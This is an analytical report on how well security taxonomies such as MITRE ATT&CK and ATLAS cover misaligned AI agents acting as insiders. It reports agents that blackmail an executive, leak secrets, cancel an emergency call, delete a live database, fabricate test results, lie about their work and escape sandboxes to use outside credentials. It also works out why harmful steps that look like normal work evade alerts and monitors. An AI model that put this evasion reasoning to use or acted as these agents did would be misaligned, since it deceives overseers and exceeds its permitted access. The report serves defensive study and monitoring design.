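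Destruction is even better covered. MITRE's *Data Destruction* (2019) includes deleting cloud databases, and cites the case of a former Cisco employee who pleaded guilty to damaging the company's network. MITRE's *Detection of Data Destruction Across Platforms via Mass Overwrite and Deletion Patterns* names the log event that records the deletion of a database cluster, and suggests flagging deletions that come from a program instead of a person using the web console. That flag is less helpful with agents, since they make all their deletions through programs, including those someone asked for.

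The company would find out that its database was gone when the service that relied on it stopped working, but it would be harder to notice early enough to prevent the loss.

Suppose three tests fail, the agent reports that they passed, and the company releases faulty software. The agent had permission to run the tests and write the report, so the logs look like those of a developer finishing a task.

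The nearest entry is Stored Data Manipulation, which MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) defines as inserting, deleting or manipulating stored data to influence outcomes or hide activity. The entry would fit well if the agent altered a saved file of results. An analyst could stretch it to cover an untrue sentence in a new report, since the term "inserting" is broad. But MITRE advises detecting manipulation by looking for changes outside expected workflows, such as a non-database program changing a database's files. When an agent writes something untrue in its own report, the program, account and location are all as expected, and only the content is wrong.

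Even if the tests were security checks, the agent's behaviour would not clearly fit Defense Impairment, which aims to stop defenders from seeing or trusting what is happening. MITRE says that these techniques involve "direct interference with defensive systems", but the agent in this example misreports what the checks found without interfering with them.

Falsely reporting test results is work sabotage, as the xz Utils backdoor was. ATT&CK had an entry for publishing a backdoored version of software, but none for a false test report. Someone would have to rerun the tests or read the original output to find the false report.

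### What a shorter chain does to the odds

If an attack has n steps and each independently raises an alert with probability p, the chance of no alert is (1 − p)^n and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of steps | Chance of at least one alert if p = 0.3 | Chance of at least one alert if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 15% |
| 2 | 51% | 4% |

An outsider who takes eight fairly conspicuous steps has a 94 per cent chance of setting off an alert, compared with 4 per cent for an agent that takes two steps that look like normal work. These figures depend on p, the chance that a single step sets off an alert, and the values of p used here are only illustrations.

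The agent's advantage comes more from how ordinary its steps look than from how few there are. If each step has a 30 per cent chance of raising an alert, cutting the steps from eight to two reduces the chance of at least one alert from 94 to 51 per cent. Keeping all eight but making them look like normal work, so that each has a 2 per cent chance, reduces it to 15 per cent. At 2 per cent per step, the agent would have to take about 35 steps for the chance of an alert to reach 51 per cent.

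Making the rules more sensitive doesn't solve this, because if the harmful steps look exactly like normal work, the rules are just as likely to fire on an honest agent's steps. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 honest two-step tasks a day. At p = 0.02, about 40 of them will set off a false alarm. If the company raises p to 0.3, it will catch about half of the harmful two-step tasks, but about 510 of the honest ones will also set off alarms.

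Companies that try to detect human insiders have the same difficulty. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in cybersecurity, reports that both hand-written rules and machine-learning systems still produce far more false positives than analysts can review.

The chance of an alert differs widely among the three harms. Copying data might involve one step that looks normal (reading, with p = 0.02) and one that doesn't (sending the data out, with p = 0.3). The chance of an alert is then 31 per cent, nearly all of it from the second step. A false test report may have no step that could trigger an alert, so n is zero and the chance of an alert is also zero, however good the company's rules are.

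### When the steps are not independent

The formula gives the wrong answer if alerts tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, either every step raises an alert or none does. An attack with eight steps at p = 0.3 then has a 30 per cent chance of raising an alert, the same as an attack with a single step, so the extra steps give the defender no advantage.

A security team that gets hundreds of false alarms from a coding agent could easily decide to ignore its account altogether. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the team has done this. The chance of an alert during an attack that needs eight conspicuous steps then falls from 94 to 75 per cent, and no number of further steps could raise it above 80 per cent.

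Using a second AI system as a check may help less than it seems to. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents with similar training data are likely to share blind spots and make correlated mistakes. If a monitoring model does not flag an agent's first harmful step, it is probably more likely than average to miss the next one too.

Dependence can also help the defender, if one alert tends to fire when another misses. Two steps at p = 0.3 could then have up to a 60 per cent chance of raising an alert, compared with 51 per cent if the alerts were independent. But at p = 0.02, two steps have at most a 4 per cent chance, however the company arranges its alerts. To do better, the company would need to judge the steps together, as in the loose correlation that Feffer and colleagues recommend, and that works only if the combination is unusual for an honest agent.

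### What narrow permissions put back

The 4 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the agent's job already gives it everything it needs. The company has a lot of control over whether that is true.

The coding agent in this example has no login for production. To destroy the database, it might have to find a credential, move to the production system, gain extra rights there and delete the data. ATT&CK has entries for all four steps. If each step has a 30 per cent chance of raising an alert (p = 0.3), the chance of at least one alert is back up to 76 per cent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left so many catalogued traces partly because OpenAI had given them such narrow permissions.

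Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, instead of letting it inherit all the permissions of the person who started it. This limits the damage an agent can do and makes the logs more informative, since each action is tied to a particular task. They acknowledge that people may have to approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from its recommendations, though this advice is close to what security teams have long recommended for human accounts.

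Companies don't always follow it. About 4,200 of the alerts in The Hacker News' figures were genuine risks, including coding agents running with their permission safeguards turned off.

Some harms also leave catalogued traces, however broad the agent's permissions are. An agent that steals data has to transfer it somewhere. An agent that took over the company's computers for its own purposes would come under Compute Hijacking, which MITRE defines as using the computing resources of "co-opted systems" for demanding tasks. That wording fits an outsider better than an agent authorised to use those computers, but a large enough seizure would still slow down other people's work or increase the bill.

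An agent also has fewer ways to take data out than an employee does. Gekker and colleagues point out that it can't plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a secure door or read a password from a notebook without human help. Anything it steals on its own has to cross a network, where the company has a chance to record it.

So for theft, destruction and the seizure of computing power, the difference between an agent and an outsider may be fairly small in a well-run company. Narrow permissions don't prevent the false test report, because the agent has to run tests and report the results to do its job.

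### How an agent differs from a human insider

A dishonest human developer could skip most of the same steps. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They reason that both have authorised access and can act against the organisation's wishes. Most of the US government's insider-risk policies define an insider as a person, so programmes based on them may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to close this gap.

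That seems right as policy, but "indistinguishable" is too strong, because at least four differences affect how likely a defender is to notice an agent.

A company may run hundreds of copies of one model with different permissions, so that one copy can read the code, another can release software and a third can approve payments. Companies divide such duties among employees because several people are unlikely to independently want to do the same harm, and recruiting an accomplice is risky. Copies of a misaligned model may all share the same misaligned goals from the start. Gekker and colleagues argue that having one agent approve another's actions is therefore a weaker safeguard than having one person approve another's.

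Copies also give the defender more chances to detect an attack. If 50 copies each carry out a harmful task, and each task has an independent 4 per cent chance of setting off an alert, the chance of at least one alert is about 87 per cent. But somebody still has to distinguish that alert from the false alarms.

**Exploration.** MITRE's experiments with employees suggested that the best time to catch an insider is while they are still finding and gathering material. A colleague or a monitoring system may well flag an employee who opens 500 files in an hour. But a coding agent finds and gathers material for every task, so an agent that opens that many files is probably looking for a bug.

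Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. The employer can therefore compare their later behaviour with an earlier, honest period. An AI agent's misalignment may come from its training, in which case the agent is misaligned from its first day and the company's record of its normal behaviour already reflects that.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat" and argues that taxonomies organised by type of attack misclassify it because it has no external adversary. The survey also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent, but this follows only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly whenever anyone evaluates it. Many misaligned agents may be less consistent, and testing can catch those.

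An employee who steals or lies at work risks dismissal and perhaps prison, which presumably deters many people. An agent has no career or freedom to lose. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a related distinction between insider risk from people, which depends on their motivation and limited attention, and the risk from agents, which comes from their autonomy.

It isn't obvious that this makes agents more dangerous overall. They also lack some of the usual reasons for harming an employer: they have no debts, and Martin and Mercer note that they don't take out grievances against their managers. An agent that doesn't mind being caught may be careless and therefore easier to catch, but it might still try to avoid detection if being caught would stop it from achieving its goal.

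Companies can test agents in ways that no employee would tolerate, which is a large advantage. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests that match the agent's actual job and surroundings. A company could give the coding agent a hundred pieces of software with known faults and check whether its reports mention them. An agent might still pass if it lies only occasionally or behaves better when it suspects a test. But the company would at least be checking the content of the reports, where a false test result would appear.

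## What has agent misbehaviour inside permitted work looked like?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so they were likely to use techniques that ATT&CK lists. Agents doing office and programming work have misbehaved too, sometimes through nothing more technical than an email or a status report. The evidence on these agents is patchier, and the most striking evidence comes from situations that researchers invented.

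### Blackmail from an ordinary email account

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model chooses a harmful action by itself because it serves the model's goal. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the same job at fictional companies. Each played Alex, an agent that could read all of a company's email and send messages without approval.

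In the blackmail scenario, Alex learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Alex down that afternoon. In the espionage scenario, Alex works for a military contractor and has access to secret blueprints. Someone claiming to be from a rival company asks for them.

The researchers put two kinds of pressure on the models, separately and together. Some emails said that a newer model was about to replace Alex. Some versions gave Alex a goal that conflicted with the company's, instructing it to serve American interests while the company moved towards a more global outlook. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone or leak anything. The table shows how often seven of the 16 models did so in 100 runs of each version.

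| Model | Blackmail, with both pressures | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. With both pressures present, direct instructions not to blackmail or leak reduced both behaviours in Claude Opus 4 but did not stop either. Its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent and its leak rate from 96 to 75 per cent.

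These scenarios are contrived, as Anthropic admits. The researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and closed off the harmless options. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind and that the rest of the board was unreachable. The important facts also appeared close together, which may have hinted that the models were supposed to use them.

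A model might also behave badly because it thinks the scenario is fictional. To check this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was in a test, and in 55.1 per cent of those where it said the situation was real. This counts against that explanation, although a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour.

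The rates are still nearly useless for predicting how often an agent in a real office would blackmail someone. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the experiments. But an emailed threat leaves the same traces however likely it is, so the artificial setup matters much less for judging the taxonomies.

### Would an alert have noticed Alex?

ATT&CK has an entry for Alex's first step, Email Collection. But reading email was Alex's job, so an alert on that entry would have fired constantly during normal work.

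ATT&CK has no good entry for the threat itself. The closest is probably Financial Theft, which includes extortion, but Alex asked for no money. A mail server's log would show an authorised agent writing to an executive at its own company, so someone would have to read the message to notice anything wrong. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 instead wrote to Johnson's wife, pretending to be an automated security system required by company policy to notify her. ATT&CK's Impersonation entry fits that reasonably well, but detecting it would also require reading the message.

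The leak is easier to classify, because ATT&CK's Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol covers sending data out by email. An alert on every outgoing message would be useless for an agent that handles correspondence, but an alert on blueprints in attachments could work well, since the contractor presumably rarely emails its blueprints to strangers.

In a third, more extreme scenario, Johnson was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and Alex could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled the call in more than half of their runs. MITRE's catalogue for industrial control systems has an entry for suppressing alarms, but Alex had permission to cancel false alarms. An alert on every cancellation would also have fired during each fire drill.

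Johnson was a human obstacle, unlike the technical ones in the Hugging Face attack. An agent can try to get round a person using the email account it already has, so the idea that a thwarted agent will start to look like an intruder applies mainly to technical obstacles.

All 16 models are now old, and later tests have mostly used other set-ups. One later test was a honeypot evaluation of Google's Gemini, which gave the model tempting chances to misbehave. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* reports that, in results released in May 2026, Gemini did not scheme of its own accord in a genuine deployment setting inside the company. It schemed or sabotaged work in a few of the tests, but only when the prompts encouraged it to act independently, think about its own situation or have hidden goals. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that models almost never misbehaved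 without some pressure to do so. The results are less reassuring about companies that tell their agents to pursue a goal at all costs.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the largest public collection of cases that didn't come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR, the non-profit whose researchers helped to examine the Hugging Face attack, gathered them for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026.

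METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* names four kinds of behaviour among the cases, and a single case can involve more than one. The four kinds correspond roughly to ATT&CK as follows.

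| What the agent did | Nearest ATT&CK entry | Would an alert separate it from normal work? |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped from a sandbox | Escape to Host | Usually, since few jobs require an agent to leave its sandbox |
| Gained extra permissions | Several techniques under Privilege Escalation | Often, but not if the agent found a working login and used it |
| Fabricated results | No close match, unless it altered saved data | No |
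| Covered its tracks | Indicator Removal, if it deleted logs or files | Sometimes, but agents also delete files for good reasons |

ATT&CK covers the first two rows well, in which an agent exceeds its access. It covers fabricated results poorly, and these are the real equivalent of the coding agent's false test report. It covers concealment only in part, because it lists deleting a log as a technique but not writing a summary that misleads by leaving out an awkward fact.

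METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if somebody had applied it. Such monitoring depends little on lists of attacker techniques. A security alert triggered by a known technique doesn't check what the agent told the user against what it did. A reviewer can do this with a transcript, which records the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and what it then told the user. For example, the reviewer can compare a claim that the tests passed with the output of the tests.

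The 44 cases can't show how common this misbehaviour is. Eighteen come from METR's evaluations, where METR found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models. A company that publishes its incidents will supply more of the cases, so Anthropic's models don't necessarily misbehave more than other companies' models.

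METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the severity of each case. Seven of the cases come from that model's own system card, so it may have been grading its own behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about the scores, though it casts little doubt on whether the incidents happened.

### Agents that deleted things

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

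ATT&CK has an entry for deleting data, called Data Destruction. Coding agents delete and rebuild test databases all the time, so an alert on every deletion would be of little use. An alert on deletions from the live database would probably have been right, but it would have come after the data was gone. Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with made-up data and lied about test results. No alert on an ATT&CK technique would have detected this behaviour, and far fewer people would have heard about it without the deletion.

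An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did something similar on a smaller scale. A researcher asked it to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. It shut down all the similar evaluations on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. The nearest ATT&CK entry is Service Stop. Defenders couldn't have used an alert on that entry to distinguish the harmful action from the requested one, because the two differed only in how many evaluations the model stopped and whose they were.

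A more dramatic case from May 2026 is much less certain. *Gemini Deletes 30,000 Lines of Production Code in Autonomous AI Incident* reports that a Gemini coding agent removed large parts of a live application and produced false status reports. The story is based on a Reddit post, and according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, Google had not independently verified it. A tampered software package had also reportedly influenced the agent. If so, this was at least partly an outside attack, which ATT&CK covers under Supply Chain Compromise, and it is poor evidence about agents that go wrong without an attacker.

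### Reaching for credentials outside a sandbox

Anthropic has since built a test, called Siren, of whether agents doing routine work will exceed their access. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models ordinary tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. The test used 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait included files, credentials and imitation internet services. Task descriptions could stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never told it to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to.

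Newer models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox much less often than older ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5.

Other reports of Siren give different numbers because Anthropic separately measures how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, uses what is there, and uses it without reasonable authorisation. For the last and strictest measure, 杨 gives 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The 3.1 and 39 per cent figures probably come from the second measure. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent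 of scenarios, a range Faisal (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*.

ATT&CK has entries for what the models did in these scenarios. Breaking out of the sandbox is Escape to Host, finding a password in a file is Unsecured Credentials, and logging in with it is Valid Accounts. A company could also set an alert on the sandbox's boundary, which an honest agent has little reason to cross. Misbehaviour inside permitted work is unlikely to be much easier to detect by technique than it is here.

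Even so, the alert would be weak evidence of how badly the agent had behaved. The newest models made unauthorised use of what they found in about 2 to 8 per cent of the scenarios where they reached outside the sandbox. Most companies would still want an alert for every crossing, because each one reveals a hole in the sandbox. An alert on the use of a credential has a similar limit. If the 39 and 25.8 per cent figures for Mythos 5 come from the same runs, Anthropic judged that about a third of the model's uses of outside material had some reasonable authorisation. Making that judgement requires knowledge of the task, which a log of logins doesn't contain.

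Models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when the researchers described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. This suggests that many of the models had been careless about the boundary or unsure where it was, since a model determined to get out would probably have paid less attention to the rules.

The low rates for new models could also mean that they have become better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a different set of Anthropic's tests, in which researchers looked inside the models for signs that they were treating the situation as a test. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, those signs were linked to a substantive choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction, or how much, this awareness changes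 the model's behaviour.

Test awareness probably doesn't explain most of the improvement on Siren. By the same measure, it affected similar shares of transcripts from Opus 5.5 (36 per cent) and Mythos 5.1 (35 per cent), yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7 per cent of Siren scenarios and the Claude 5.5 models in no more than 1.6 per cent. The comparison is rough, since a model might recognise one kind of test more easily than another. Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, but thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

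### Overeager agents

Developers' monitoring of everyday work is a useful check on staged tests, which show what agents will do when tempted. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks, and that most of the events it flagged came from agents misinterpreting something or being overeager to achieve the user's goal, not from adversarial intent.

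Anthropic reported something similar in September 2026 about its model Mythos 5.1. The unwanted actions it describes occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single model outputs) and were aimed at finishing the user's task. Its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. Separately, an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated this as low severity.

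A rate below 0.01 per cent is low, but it still allows up to 100 such completions per million, and large companies run agents on that scale. "Most" is also vague when the worry is about a small minority. Both companies are describing their own products, though the claim that agents usually overreach to finish a task fits METR's cases and Siren fairly well.

Overeagerness creates a problem for taxonomies that classify actions by the attacker's goal. If an agent takes a colleague's password to finish a report on time, an analyst can file that under Credential Access, and an alert may well catch it. The analyst would then normally ask what the intruder plans to do with the password. But the agent may plan nothing beyond finishing the report, in which case a team that looks for the rest of the attack won't find one. The team would do better to find out which task the agent was working on and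 what had blocked it.

### Which cases get recorded

None of this evidence shows an agent quietly working against its employer for months while doing its job. METR's collection shows individual acts of overreach and deception. METR judged that the most serious cases approached what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, a copy running outside its developer's control. Keeping such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down seemed well beyond the agents' abilities. METR made that judgement before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents kept up an unauthorised campaign for days, and the models have improved a great deal since.

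Long, deliberate subversion may be rare. The monitoring results and the control runs in Anthropic's experiments both suggest this, and a company would probably find some clumsy attempts if many agents were trying. But as with human intruders, the record contains only the cases that somebody noticed. If crude and subtle sabotage were equally common, and reviewers caught 90 per cent of the crude cases and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, the record would contain nine crude cases for every subtle one, and agents would seem worse at sabotage than they are.

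Most of the cases that became public had effects that were easy to notice. Lemkin's database disappeared, and the researcher's colleagues lost their evaluations. The effects are harder to notice when an agent makes a safety test slightly too easy or recommends the second-best of two designs. Even if a reviewer does notice, an honest mistake is usually the likelier explanation, and the case may never be listed as an incident.

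Reading transcripts helps to detect misbehaviour, particularly when the agent has written down its reasoning. Shah and Flynn expect this to become less reliable as models learn to reason without visible text or to detect monitoring. Searches of transcripts can also miss obvious cases. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts of the fourth break-in, and it found the break-in only because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

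METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, those researchers would need to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An investigation could also start only after somebody had noticed the incident.

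## Can the taxonomies be extended to misaligned agents?

The incidents involving agents suggest some obvious additions to ATT&CK, such as entries for fabricated results and unauthorised messages between agents. MITRE already keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on or through AI systems, and others have written lists of what a rogue agent might do. These lists differ mainly in whether the agent itself can be the adversary and in how much evidence an entry needs.

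### ATLAS and its adversaries

The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to ATT&CK tactics, such as Initial Access and Exfiltration. The other two are AI Model Access, in which an attacker gets a way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, in which they prepare an attack on it, for instance by poisoning its training data. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, ATLAS had 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in November 2025, up from 66 techniques a month earlier. MITRE has added at least eight more techniques since then.

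ATLAS accepts weaker evidence than ATT&CK does, but tells readers how strong it is. MITRE labels a technique Feasible if researchers have shown that it can work, Demonstrated if someone such as a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and Realized if attackers have used it in a real incident. Many of the entries added in 2026 concern agents, including these five:

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Evidence label |
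|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Configuration | Gets hold of files that describe an agent's tools and instructions | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Tampers with a tool that an agent relies on | Realized |
| Agentic Resource Consumption | Gets an agent to run up large costs | Feasible |
| AI Agent | Uses the victim's own agent for command and control | Demonstrated |
| Local AI Agent | Takes over a machine by controlling the agent on it | Demonstrated |

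In all five, the agent is the attacker's target or tool. MITRE also defines each of the 16 tactics by what "the adversary" is doing. Its other work on AI security has a similar focus. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for the techniques that adversaries rely on most. MITRE's (2026) first attack scenarios for testing AI systems included prompt injection against companies' chatbots.

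An analyst could still use ATLAS's labels for a misaligned agent. If the coding agent from the earlier example sent private code to an outside account, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation would describe the action well, even though nobody was attacking. Work sabotage is harder to place. The Impact tactic comes closest, since its description mentions business processes that look fine although an adversary has altered them. A falsified test report has much the same effect, but the agent that runs the process also corrupts it.

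ATLAS lists Generative AI Model Alignment as a mitigation. For an agent, this includes training it to take "actions that remain in scope of the designated task". Treating alignment as a defence makes sense in a catalogue of attacks, because a well-aligned model should be harder for an attacker to misuse. But ATLAS's tactics have no obvious place for an agent that misbehaves because its alignment training failed.

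### Scoring frameworks against possible threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared 16 security and governance frameworks to see which threats they miss. Their paper, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, is another response to NIST's request for information about agents. They first wrote an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work, then had a generative model propose about 1,700 threats, which a specialist with an NVIDIA certification reviewed. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories, and they scored every framework against each one on a three-point scale.

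The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, came first with 65.3 per cent coverage. Across all 16 frameworks, average scores were lowest for non-determinism (1.231), meaning that agents behave unpredictably, and data leakage (1.340). Five threats were not covered by any framework.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems inconsistent with OWASP's leading score of 65.3 per cent. The most likely explanation is that they scored each threat from 1 to 3 and divided the average by 3 to get the percentage. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the 2 that they treat as the minimum acceptable. If so, the percentages overstate coverage, because a framework that covered nothing would score 1 on every threat and still get 33 per cent. If zero coverage counted as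 zero, OWASP's score would be about 48 per cent.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a framework fits misaligned agents. None of the nine categories is for agents that pursue their own ends. Non-determinism is probably the nearest, but unpredictability and misalignment can each occur without the other. The threats also came mostly from a language model's reasoning about how systems might fail, and only one specialist checked them. A framework therefore scores well if it covers the problems the model identified, whether or not those problems occur.

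OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, ends with a category called Rogue Agents, which covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. An outside attack may have started the problem, but the category is about what the agent does afterwards. It includes agents whose goals drift and agents that exploit a badly chosen measure of success. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent assigned to reduce cloud costs does so by deleting backups.

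That example involves no outsider and would fit easily among the cases of overeager agents. The category is useful for getting companies to consider the risk. But it puts sabotage, collusion and deleted backups under a single heading, so it is as coarse as the kill chain's last phase.

### A matrix for rogue agents

A practitioner who had led a company's cybersecurity for several years published a much more detailed list in 2026. It borrows ATT&CK's structure, treats the rogue agent as an intelligent insider, and arranges 25 techniques under six tactics, roughly in order of escalation. In the six tactics, the agent learns about its surroundings, avoids oversight, gets resources such as money and computing power, takes data or a copy of itself outside, runs copies elsewhere, and keeps them going when people try to shut them down.

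Each technique has one of four evidence labels. Full means that agents have completed the technique from start to finish, and Partial means that they have completed part of it. Theoretical means that the technique comes from earlier literature, and Proposed means that the practitioner suggested it.

| Tactic | Full | Partial | Theoretical | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
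| Defence Evasion | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource Acquisition | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replication | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

ATT&CK already covers the four techniques with the Full label: exploring a system with basic commands, finding passwords and keys, collecting an organisation's internal information, and sending its data outside.

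A Full label means only that agents can do something. The practitioner warns that most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers had often told the agent to do exactly what they were testing. The evidence for collecting internal information comes from a real attack, but a state-sponsored group carried it out using Claude as a tool. ATLAS's Realized label, by contrast, means that real attackers have chosen to use the technique. The equivalent for a misaligned agent would be a label for things agents have done without being asked.

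Several of the Partial labels are also out of date, including those for breaking out of containment, spreading to other machines and controlling a network of compromised machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did all three, although the matrix lists agents' success at building a robust network of compromised machines as close to zero. The practitioner half expected the labels to be out of date, since many of the evaluations behind them were at least a year old, and recommends new ratings whenever a major model comes out.

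The matrix is organised around the steps an agent would take towards escape, so 11 of the 25 techniques come under Replication and Persistence. It has little on work sabotage. The nearest entry is Sandbagging, in which an agent does badly on a test of its abilities so that it seems less dangerous. No entry covers an agent that puts a fault in a product or recommends the worse of two designs.

Still, the matrix fills some of ATT&CK's gaps. The table below lists five things that agents did for which ATT&CK has no good entry.

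| What the agent did | Nearest entry in the matrix |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left messages for one another | No close match |
| They risked failing their own tasks to help other agents | No match |
| They tried to mislead the automated scorer | Oversight Evasion |
| Alex blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's experiment | Human Manipulation |
| Replit's agent made up data and lied about test results | Oversight Evasion, at a stretch |

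Two of the five fit well and one fits loosely, but the entries that fit are very broad. Oversight Evasion covers any attempt to get past a monitor, a reviewer or a safety filter, so an analyst could file almost any dishonest output there. The matrix's author says Human Manipulation is broad on purpose. Neither entry gives a security team a particular trace to look for, although the matrix includes useful precautions, such as random audits by people.

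*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner et al., July 2026) introduced a taxonomy for Google DeepMind that keeps many of ATT&CK's tactics and adds some for AI insiders. The additions are based on theory rather than observed cases.

### The case for forecasts

One argument for extending ATT&CK in this way is that security teams already know how to use it. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS partly because it has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box to tick. This is one consultancy's experience, but it is consistent with OpenAI's failure to pass on word of the agents' message board.

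Supporters also want the entries to be ready before the harm happens. The practitioner behind the rogue-agent matrix argues that once an agent is running on rented machines outside its developer's network, the cloud company that owns the machines may be the only organisation that can see it and switch it off. Developers and cloud companies would need to agree on what to look for and who does what, and rehearse their response, before an agent escapes. It is hard to rehearse without a list of what the agent might do.

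### The case against them

The obvious objection is that ATT&CK's authority comes from its evidence. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", so analysts who use an entry trust that somebody has suffered that kind of attack. They can usually look up who did it and with what tools, and test a detection rule against the traces the attackers left. A forecast has no past attackers or traces to study, so an analyst who writes a rule for it has to guess what the behaviour would look like in a log.

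Forecasts can also misdirect attention. If a company adopts the rogue-agent matrix and tries to cover every technique in it, spending equal effort on each, 44 per cent of the work will go on replication and persistence. None will go specifically on fabricated results, although METR has documented real cases.

A supporter can reply that severity matters as well as frequency. Suppose a company has ten false test reports a year and each costs it $10,000, for a total of $100,000. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year that one of its agents escapes and does $10 billion of damage. The expected cost of an escape is $1 million a year, ten times as much, even though it has never happened. ATT&CK's rule works because most attacks have many victims, and later victims can learn from earlier ones. It works much less well if the first case could be a catastrophe.

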